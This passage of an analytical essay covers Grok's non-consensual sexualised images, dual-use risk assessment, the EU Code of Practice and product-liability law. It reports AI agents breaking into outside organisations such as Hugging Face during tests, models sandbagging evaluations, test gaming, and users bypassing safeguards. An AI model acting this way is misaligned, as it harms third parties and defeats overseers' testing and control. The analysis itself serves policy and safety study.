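The best evidence on displacement comes from the closure of a website rather than from a model's refusals. MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images without consent. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied deepfake activity on three other sites. For each site, they combined trends in other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the House vote and the closure.

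Overall activity did not fall on any of the three sites. Average weekly posts exceeded the estimate by 737 in one site's deepfake section, 103 in another's AI section and 3,294 on 4chan's request board. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for AI-made or altered sexual images of someone, often a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mainly moved activity elsewhere, but the increases look too large for that to be the whole explanation. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over roughly seven years, or about 130 a week, much less than the rise on the first site alone. Image tools were also improving throughout 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts but not other pornography, so comparing the two could make ordinary growth look like an effect of the closure. And the rise on the first site began in March, before either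 event. The study is good reason to doubt that closing one site reduced the total, but we can't tell from it how many users moved.

The study's subjects were also committed enough to use specialised sites, while Grok's users on X seem to have been less committed. The 20,000 Grok images that Bouchaud collected came from 8,500 users, an average of between two and three each. That looks more like many people trying something than a small group of enthusiasts, although the sample may have missed heavier use.

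The size of the Grok episode also makes complete displacement unlikely. The Times estimated that Grok was making 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, while 4chan's request board received about 1,500 posts a day in the period Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. If even 1% of Grok's images had become requests there, the board's traffic would have more than doubled. Apps and private bots could have absorbed more without anyone noticing, and no study cited here tracked Grok's users after the limits took effect. But undressing apps, Telegram bots and open models were all available before December, so people determined to make such images did not need to wait for Grok.

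Refusals therefore probably stop many casual users but few committed ones. The evidence does not support a more exact estimate for either group.

### The contributions of the model, the product and the platform

Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every one. The people and photographs were the same, so the difference in results came from the chatbots. These companies' systems can generate pictures of people, so the refusals presumably reflected defaults rather than a lack of ability. The test can't show whether those defaults came from the models' weights or from filters, but that doesn't matter for deciding whether a different default was feasible.

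xAI seems to have chosen its defaults deliberately. According to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, the company relaxed its restrictions on sexual material as part of an effort to increase use, and ignored internal warnings about the risks. The newspaper relied on documents and on interviews with former employees and others, some of them anonymous.

A permissive default does not explain the timing of the flood, though. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* also lists a May 2025 404 Media article whose headline says that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X. So Grok was already complying with some such requests about seven months before the flood. Two things changed in late December: Grok gained a one-click editing feature, and Musk showed his followers what it could do. These changes came within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

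Researchers told Fortune (2026) that the scale was unprecedented because X gave Grok a built-in way to distribute pictures, which other chatbots lack. A user could humiliate a woman in front of her own followers without saving or uploading anything. Each public picture also showed other users what to ask for, much as Illies and Meijers would predict, since people can't choose an option they don't know about.

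Civitai and Hugging Face both host variants of the same models, so comparing them is another way to see what a platform contributes. Hawkins and colleagues compared the share of variants on each platform that depicted real people.

| Base model | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.3% | 11% |
| Flux | 14.5% | 35% |

Hugging Face's rules prohibited depicting people without their consent. At the time, Civitai's rules restricted the example images that users could display but did not rule out the models themselves. The sites also attract different users, and the team counted only LoRA variants on Civitai, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The base model also matters, since Flux had the higher share on both sites.

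In the formula for harmful acts, an edit button and a public audience mostly affect how many people try, while the model's default determines how many of those attempts it completes. Because these factors multiply, Grok's permissive default did limited damage while few people used it for this purpose. The same edit button on a chatbot that refused as consistently as ChatGPT did in the Reuters test would have produced few such images, however many people pressed it.

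## What use tendencies imply for dual-use assessment

Photoshop and Grok can both edit a photograph of a woman to make her appear undressed. Both are therefore *dual-use* in the usual sense, meaning that they can serve beneficial or harmful purposes, and an assessor who considered only whether the harmful use was possible would have to treat them the same. That test would have been little help in predicting what happened in the winter of 2025–26, when Grok's account posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

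The idea of dual use comes from export control, where it meant having both civilian and military uses. The EU's 2021 export regulation still defines it that way. Officials make this definition workable by listing specific goods with technical limits, so an exporter needs a licence for a very precise machine tool but not for every lathe.

Nobody can write such a list for a model that people use for nearly everything they do with words, code and pictures. Any capable model can write a convincing lie, so asking whether someone could misuse a model doesn't help anyone choose between capable models. Floridi's distinction between dual use and double charge likewise implies that knowing a technology is dual-use doesn't settle whether it does more harm than good.

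The US government tried a narrower test in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. This test could separate strong models from weak ones, but it could not distinguish a model that edits photos of strangers to make them look naked from an equally capable model that refuses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

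### Asking which harms become likelier

An assessment of likelihood estimates how much more often, if at all, people will commit a particular harm because of the model, and which people will do so. "The model can write phishing emails" is a finding about possibility. A finding about likelihood might be that people without technical skill will run three times as many phishing campaigns as before, while organised gangs will run about as many (the figures are invented). The second finding is more useful because it helps the developer choose a remedy. An agent's refusals can stop some unskilled fraudsters, but if the increase came from gangs, the developer would do better to warn the companies that make email scanners.

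A use tendency is only part of a dual-use assessment, because it doesn't measure how bad each act is. In the invented figures from the start, a model added 14,200 abusive images and 20 break-ins a year, and had a tendency towards the images but not the break-ins. If each image does $1,000 of harm and each break-in $1 million, the images do $14.2 million of extra harm and the break-ins $20 million. An assessor can use the total harm to judge how worried to be. The comparison with legitimate uses is more useful for deciding how to respond, since restricting an ability that helps owners and intruders equally will deprive the owners of a lot of help.

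Tendencies are hard to measure. Developers seldom know how many people want to commit a given harm, and researchers disagree about more than a million of the many images Grok produced. But some decisions don't need the whole calculation. When a developer compares two defaults for one product, the number of people with the motive is the same for both, so it cancels out. If the share who try is also the same, the developer only needs to compare how likely the model is to comply and how likely the misuse is to succeed.

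Testers can estimate a model's compliance rate with a fairly small test. If a model complies with 10 of 200 harmful test requests, its true rate for requests of that kind is probably between 3% and 9%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish the model easily from one that complies with 180. The bigger doubt is whether the test requests resemble what people really ask for.

### How the EU's Code of Practice divides up the risk

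The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models.

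The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sorts the possible sources of systemic risk into three lists. The last column below relates each list to the formula for harmful acts and is not part of the Code.

| Source of risk | Items | Examples | What it mostly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Hacking, persuasion, using tools | Whether people try, and whether they succeed |
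| Propensities | 10 | Discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", collusion with other AI systems | Harm that no user sought |
| Affordances and setting | 13 | Access to tools, release strategy, number of users, how easily attackers can remove safeguards, offence–defence balance | Every step, from motive to success |

The third list includes the offence–defence balance, which nobody can determine by testing a model in isolation. The Code therefore gives weight to the view that risk lies in the setting. It also gives weight to the affected environment, whose vulnerability it lists as a separate item.

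Most of the ten propensities concern what a model does on its own, and none is a readiness to help users who ask for something harmful. The closest are disregard for fundamental rights and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for other people's legally protected interests. A developer could stretch either to cover a model that undresses strangers in photos on request, but the chapter mostly treats refusals as a safeguard that developers add, alongside filters and limits on access.

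Signatories to the Code first identify risks and estimate the probability and severity of harm from each. They then decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. The estimates can be as simple as "unlikely" and "high impact". Although signatories estimate likelihood, they normally judge acceptability using risk tiers defined by capabilities, and they "may additionally incorporate" propensities or estimates of risk. A company can therefore follow the Code with tiers based on capability alone. If its model stays below the tier at which it promised stronger safeguards, the company need not act on the model's permissive defaults.

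Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over models. For weapons and cyberattacks, the chapter defines the risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This applies Morrow's idea of falling costs to misuse. The chapter does not require signatories to compare the lowering of these barriers with the effect on legitimate uses.

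The chapter covers sexual images made without consent less firmly. Samwald and colleagues include them among the examples that signatories should draw on when they look for further systemic risks. However, the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. People were already using much older software to make fake nude images of strangers, so a developer could argue that this harm falls outside the chapter, even though the evidence that defaults matter is strongest for this misuse. The EU has dealt with it separately. An amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit content without the subject's consent from 2 December 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

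#### Testing with and without safeguards

A model may refuse a task it can do, so the chapter provides for tests of versions with the fewest safeguards. The company's own evaluation teams get these versions before release where appropriate. After release, outside evaluators get them too, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Evaluators also need enough staff and money to find refusals that make a model look less able than it is, and they must be as skilled at drawing out its abilities as the attackers they are worried about.

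Developers then give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, two estimates of each risk, one with the safeguards in place and one with the model's full abilities drawn out. The difference is the developer's own estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the risk. If the first estimate is low and the second is high, the model's safety depends on how hard the safeguards are to remove.

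Both companies and models can game such tests. A model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and signatories have to use methods that make this less likely. Defaults are probably easier to game than abilities. A developer can train a model to refuse the questions in a well-known test while barely changing how it answers reworded versions, and *PropensityBench* found that just renaming a forbidden tool could nearly quadruple a model's score. Evaluators can respond by using unpublished questions and monitoring what happens after release.

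Someone also has to check the evaluation results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

### What the AI Office has enforced

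The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The procedure for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August, under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

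According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor how people use models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Monitoring is the most relevant of these subjects to misuse, because it could produce the missing figures on how many people attempt a harm and how often a model helps them.

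Attention has since moved to how models themselves behave. During tests in the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to the European Commission, the panel of scientists that advises the office held a special meeting on 9 October on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor new models. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was also asking both companies how they had changed their practices.

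The dispute raises doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers point out that the Act exempts research. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open within weeks, but the Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

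No user had asked those agents to attack anyone. The cases may establish how much authority the office has over a developer's tests, but they are unlikely to settle whether releasing a model with permissive defaults breaches the Act.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Companies' own rules also depend mainly on capability. In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each named dangerous abilities and promised stronger safeguards for models that had them. Meta's thresholds are more specific about who would benefit. For biological and chemical weapons, one threshold is giving people of low or moderate skill help with medium-impact weapons, and another is giving highly skilled people help with high-impact ones. In cybersecurity, one threshold is reliably finding and exploiting critical flaws in well-protected software before defenders can find and patch them.

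Meta applied these thresholds to its coding model, Code World Model, before publishing the model's weights. The team compared it with three open models from Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and the others solved 7, 10 and 11. None of the four took over any of ten practice machines. Code World Model also scored no higher than the others in chemistry and biology, and Meta concluded that the release would add no catastrophic risk beyond what open models already posed.

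That is an assessment of marginal risk, and it has a known weakness, which is that each release can become part of the baseline for the next. The tests also show how a model's default behaviour can distort a measurement of its ability. OpenAI's model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the hard challenges, and Meta noticed that it sometimes gave general advice instead of doing the work. If that was a mild form of refusal, its score understates what a determined user could get from it.

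Meta didn't retrain the models to remove refusals before testing them, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is too optimistic for a model with public weights, since one expert can remove the refusals and share the altered copy with everybody else. Meta recognises that such retraining would make its tests more complete and plans to include it in future.

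Meta also ran preliminary propensity tests. Code World Model behaved in undesirable ways about as often as most of the open models, while gpt-oss-120b did so substantially less often. The tests were worth running because the results matter to people who use the model as shipped. But Meta based its decision to release the model on the capability thresholds, and a better propensity score would have offered little protection against anyone willing to retrain it. Meta also ran the tests with the settings that gave the best general performance, assuming users would choose the same ones, but people who download a model can choose others.

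In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the second public draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The guidance goes beyond whether harmful uses are possible by encouraging developers to judge marginal risk, and it covers both the period before release and the monitoring of misuse afterwards. It takes its subject from the definition of dual-use foundation models in Biden's order, but it is closer to an assessment of likelihood than that definition is.

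### Two equally able models

Whether an assessor should give a developer credit for cautious defaults depends on who can remove them. Suppose two image models have the same abilities, but one has permissive defaults and the other has cautious ones. Each developer could host its model or publish the weights. In each case, 1,000 people try to make fake nude images of someone they know. 100 of them are determined, and the other 900 are casual users who give up if the model refuses, unless they find an easy alternative.

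All the numbers in this example are invented. The permissive model complies with 90% of casual users, and all determined users get what they want. The cautious model complies with 5% of casual users, and 40% of determined users get round its safeguards. If the weights are public, every determined user can remove the refusals, and 60% of the casual users the model refuses find an app that runs an altered copy.

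| Model | Casual users who succeed | Determined users who succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, hosted | 810 | 100 | 910 |
| Cautious, hosted | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Permissive, downloadable | 864 | 100 | 964 |
| Cautious, downloadable | 558 | 100 | 658 |

Cautious defaults prevent 91% of the abuse when the developer hosts the model, but only 32% when anyone can download it. An assessor who looked only at capability would rate all four cases the same and miss most of what the hosted model's developer could do to reduce the harm.

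The result for downloadable models depends heavily on how many casual users find an altered copy. If 10% did so instead of 60%, cautious defaults would prevent 75% of the abuse. To estimate that share, assessors can check evidence such as how often people download altered versions of earlier models and whether popular apps run them. They shouldn't assume that a default is worthless just because an expert can remove it, or that it will last because most users can't remove it themselves.

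Now suppose the harm is a deadly pathogen, and two equally able language models could help someone make one. Only five people would try, all determined. If each has a 40% chance of getting round the hosted model's safeguards, the chance that at least one gets its help is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. To bring that below 5%, the developer would have to reduce each person's chance to about 1%. Safeguards only as good as those that prevented nine-tenths of the abusive images would hardly reduce this risk.

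For harms like this, an assessor should start from what the model can do without safeguards. If the weights are public, the assessor should give safeguards no credit and should include what the model can do after malicious retraining. If the developer hosts the model, the assessor can give safeguards credit once skilled attackers have tried hard to defeat them and nearly always failed. The assessor would still have to estimate how much the model would help someone who must then succeed in a laboratory.

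A hosted model can also become downloadable if somebody steals its weights. Signatories of the EU Code therefore have to protect the weights against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They don't have to do this for a model less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little.

Developers can also change a model's defaults quickly. xAI reportedly loosened its restrictions on sexual material, which could increase abuse without making the model more capable. An assessment that relied on cautious defaults is out of date once the developer loosens them. The Code requires a developer to finish a new assessment before offering a changed model if the change was deliberate and materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable.

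Caution also burdens legitimate users. Suppose the two image models also receive a million harmless requests, and the cautious one wrongly refuses 2% of them. When hosted, it refuses 20,000 harmless requests and prevents 825 abusive acts, or about 24 wrongful refusals for each act prevented. If a wrongful refusal does $1 of harm and an abusive image does $1,000, the caution is clearly worthwhile. For a downloadable model the ratio rises to about 65, although honest users can remove the refusals too, so they avoid some of that harm.

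In biology, a wrongful refusal could cost far more than $1, for instance if it delayed work on a vaccine. Signatories of the Code recognise this, and the Code encourages them to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", though it notes that precise methods take more effort than blunt ones. Checking users' identity or affiliation would spare some researchers wrongful refusals but burden those without a recognised institution. Developers therefore need to know which few requests justify such checks, and they can't learn this from a finding that misuse is possible.

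## What use tendencies imply for liability

A woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture can sue the person who asked for it, but often she can't find him or he has no money to pay damages. Victims of crimes committed with a product therefore tend to sue its maker as well. American courts have heard such claims for decades, over cars, guns and video recorders, and they sometimes hold the maker liable even though someone else misused the product.

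### Foreseeable misuse and safer designs

The victim can argue that the maker was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. She can also argue that the product had a *design defect*, a flaw in its design rather than in how the factory built one copy. In many US states, she must then show that the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer design. Some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

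Makers have to plan for how people use a product, including foreseeable misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in crashes, because crashes are bound to happen even though they are not part of a car's intended use.

A claim against the maker is harder to win when a crime led to the injury, because a court may treat the crime as a superseding cause, an event that breaks the chain between the maker's carelessness and the injury. But a crime doesn't usually break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the maker's conduct careless. A hotel with locks that anyone can open, for example, can't defend itself by blaming the burglar who opened one. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), an entertainer at a Nevada casino was wearing an oversized mask of George H. W. Bush when somebody pushed him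 from behind. The weight of the mask strained his neck, and he argued that its maker should have added a safety harness. Nevada's Supreme Court held that the push did not automatically excuse the maker, and left a jury to decide whether such a push was foreseeable.

The makers of Grok would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen the misuse of its image editor, at least after the first few days. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the companies said they began investigating on 28 December 2025, when they learned that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent. X limited the feature to paying users about eleven days later. In Reuters' tests, three rival chatbots refused the requests that Grok fulfilled. A plaintiff needs this kind of evidence to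 show that a safer design was feasible.

A claimant would still face difficulties, because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Product liability also deals mainly with physical injury and property damage, so someone who lost savings to a phishing email, or whose privacy was violated using an image model, may have to rely on other law.

### When lawful uses protect the maker

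The best-known protection for makers comes from copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy television programmes. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that selling copying equipment doesn't make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial non-infringing uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Any general-purpose model would pass that test easily.

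*MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about free file-sharing software unrelated to xAI's Grok, set a limit on this protection. The Court unanimously held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by its statements or other active steps, even if the product has lawful uses. The companies behind the software had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy, and had not tried to filter out infringing files. The Court noted that failing to filter would not be enough for liability without other evidence of intent.

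Three later rulings favour companies sued over their customers' wrongdoing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law against aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated ISIS much like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

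In June 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act barred Mexico's suit against seven gun makers and a distributor, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* explains. The Act shields the gun industry from most suits over crimes committed with its products. Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws, arguing that the makers had aided dealers who sold to traffickers. The Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because knowing that some dealers break the law is different from helping them do it.

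Then, in March 2026, the Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider that had gone on serving customers it knew were pirating music. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that liability for contributing to someone else's infringement requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only if the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that this overturns decades of lower-court rulings that had treated knowledge as enough. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), all nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sotomayor argued for keeping other forms of liability for third parties' infringement.

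These decisions make it hard to hold a company liable for someone else's wrong merely because it supplied a useful product knowing that a few customers would abuse it. A negligence or design claim, by contrast, concerns the company's own choices, and the plaintiff need not show that the company wanted anyone harmed. None of the five rulings decided whether a product was defectively designed. The gun statute allows some suits over defective designs, but if someone commits a crime by deliberately firing the gun, it treats that act as the sole legal cause of the harm. Congress would hardly have needed to write that rule if ordinary law already contained it, and the rule does not cover software.

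### What each view would have courts do

Someone who regards models as neutral tools would want courts to apply the reasoning in *Cox* to AI. The user would be liable for the misuse, and the developer would be liable only if it encouraged the misuse or built the tool for it. xAI's suit against the man in South Carolina follows this approach. A court would still have to look at how a company promoted its product, because marketing can be evidence of what the company wanted people to do.

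Morrow's advice to compare several designs for the same invention is closer to the ordinary design-defect test. A court following him would compare a permissive image editor with a cautious one rather than decide whether image editors should exist. The user would remain liable too.

Those who think risk comes from the setting in which a model is used would first ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor refer to in *AI safety is not a model property*. For a phishing email, it may be the company that runs the victim's email service. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, though they don't think such standards would be enough by themselves. A court could then treat a breach of those standards as evidence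 of negligence.

If trained models have dispositions of their own, courts should examine how a model responds to requests as well as what it can do. Refusal rates from several equally capable models would be relevant evidence, as would the developer's own test records. Dispositions would also matter when an agent does damage that no user wanted, because then there is no criminal user to blame.

### Weighing two defaults

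Judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the right-hand side is the expected harm that the precaution would prevent. B includes what legitimate users lose as well as what the company spends.

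The table uses invented numbers to apply the test to two defaults over one year. Unlike the earlier calculation about refusals, it accounts for people who are refused and then get what they want elsewhere.

| | Refuse all persuasive emails | Refuse to undress photographs of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 10,000 | 900,000 |
| Malicious requests refused | 10,000 | 810,000 |
| Refused users who succeed another way | 80% | Two-thirds |
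| Harmful acts prevented | 2,000 | 270,000 |
| Average harm per act | $50 | $1,000 |
| **Harm prevented** | **$100,000** | **$270 million** |
| Legitimate requests refused, at $1 each | 100 million | 1.1 million |
| Cost of building and running the safeguard | None | $5 million |
| **Burden** | **$100 million** | **$6.1 million** |

On these figures, a developer is clearly negligent if it lets its model undress strangers in images, but not if it lets the model write persuasive emails, because the benefit lost by refusing those emails would be a thousand times the harm prevented. The finding on undressing doesn't depend on a perfect filter, since the 1.1 million legitimate requests counted there include a million ordinary edits that the safeguard wrongly flags as abusive.

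This result also doesn't depend much on how many refused users go elsewhere, which nobody knows. If 99% of them found another tool, the refusals would still prevent 8,100 images and $8.1 million of harm, against a burden of $6.1 million. If two-thirds went elsewhere, as in the table, the safeguard would still be worth having even if the harm per image were as low as $50.

A sensible phishing victim would propose a different precaution, such as monitoring accounts for signs of mass fraud. If this cost the developer $60,000 a year and also prevented 2,000 harmful emails, failing to do it would be negligent, even though failing to refuse all persuasive emails is not.

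Individual victims also face a problem with causation. In the table, refusing to undress people prevents 270,000 of 900,000 abusive images, or 30%. A plaintiff normally has to show that her injury would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken care, but on these averages a refusal would probably not have prevented it. Every victim could therefore lose, even though the developer's plain carelessness led to 270,000 images.

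Evidence about her own case could help the claimant. She might show that the user was trying something he had just seen on X and had never used another tool. She might also argue that her injury came from Grok posting the image publicly under her own photograph, which a private app would not have done. Public authorities seeking an injunction or a penalty usually don't have to prove what each user would otherwise have done, so their cases may be easier to win.

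### Why the default can create liability when the ability does not

If a plaintiff successfully argued that xAI should not have built a model able to depict naked bodies, medical illustrators would lose a useful tool because of what other people did with it. The Court avoided that result in *Sony*, where the studios' theory would have given them control over a machine with many lawful uses.

A plaintiff who objects only to a model's default behaviour asks for much less. xAI could have the same model refuse to undress real people in photographs, without removing what it has learned about skin and clothing. Sony also lost control of each Betamax after selling it, whereas a developer that hosts a model can change the model's responses for all users at once.

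This reasoning doesn't make a developer liable for every harm its model makes more likely. Voice cloning probably helps fraudsters more than film studios, but a recording alone often doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to be copied. The tendency would not show negligence unless the plaintiff could also point to a workable precaution, such as checking for consent. A plaintiff who can point to a feasible safer default, however, doesn't have to prove a use tendency in full, because she doesn't need to compare the growth in harm with the growth in legitimate use.

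A default also matters less when the user deliberately bypasses it. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round Grok's safeguards with seemingly innocent words such as "floss". Some users may have done this, and in those cases the dispute would be about whether stronger safeguards were reasonable. But it can't explain Reuters' test results, because the reporters asked openly.

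### Rulings and findings over Grok's images

A Dutch court has already ordered changes to Grok. Offlimits, a foundation that combats online sexual abuse, asked for bans on generating child sexual abuse material and images that undress people without their express consent. xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

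The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), dated 26 March, granted the bans and backed them with penalty payments. On 6 March the companies' lawyers had written that Grok did not permit such images. Three days later Offlimits used Grok to make a video in which a real man was undressed, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. The judge found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards were effective. The judge also saw a contradiction between their claim that Grok could no longer produce child abuse material and their claim that no safeguard could be completely reliable.

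In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also rejected the argument that users bear the main responsibility. X and xAI had said that whoever types the prompt is the one using the victim's personal information. The commissioner answered that the companies collect the photographs and prompts and turn them into images, using a tool they built, host and offer commercially. By then the companies had added several layers of safeguards, but the commissioner found that they had not shown how well these worked. The companies dispute his conclusions, and JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) notes that he can't force them to comply.

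Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the Canadian decision as a warning that organisations may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse of their AI systems. Her reading is fair, but both decisions rest largely on privacy law, which makes companies responsible for how they handle personal data, so they offer little help to the victim of a phishing email. The Dutch ruling is also provisional, since the judge decided it in summary proceedings without a full trial.

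Other regulators have not finished their investigations. The European Commission opened one into X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) explains in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that it was still open in early December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, also opened an inquiry, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

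### Claims that courts have yet to decide

In the United States, the claims in the cases over Grok's images are still allegations. In January, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing the images, citing several state laws, including the one on unfair business practices (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). The same month, a woman suing as Jane Doe filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in federal court, alleging that Grok "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls". A federal judge in California has refused to pause a proposed class action over such images or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that ruling doesn't address who is liable.

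Governments have mostly used consumer protection law. In its *Complaint* (2026), the City of Baltimore seeks civil penalties and an injunction under a city ordinance. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, and several related companies on 23 November. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Virginia seeks up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000. X's safety team replied that both X and Grok prohibit the images at issue and that users deliberately got round the protections.

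Virginia's case depends on what the companies said and concealed, so a developer that disclosed its weak safeguards might escape a similar claim. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If the court accepts that argument, a permissive default could be unlawful even if the company had been honest about it.

Scripps News reports that the suits also allege xAI built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity. That would not show that xAI designed the mode for abuse, because fictional nudity is often lawful. Musk wrote in January that the setting should allow some nudity for imaginary adults but none for real people.

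Florida has gone further against OpenAI. Its 1 June suit over ChatGPT includes claims of negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of releasing a product that "facilitates and encourages harm", including self-harm and violence. If the court rules on the negligence and strict liability claims, the case could test the design theory more directly than the Grok suits do.

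California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, not misuse. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and deceiving people about safety. The state wants the court to order new practices and take away any profits from the alleged conduct. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

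No criminal user was involved, so OpenAI can't argue that a user's choice broke the chain of causation. Blaming the agents is unlikely to work either. A California law in force since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316, bars those who develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A ruling against OpenAI would show that a developer can be liable for its models' propensities, but would do little to settle responsibility for a user's crime.

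### New statutes

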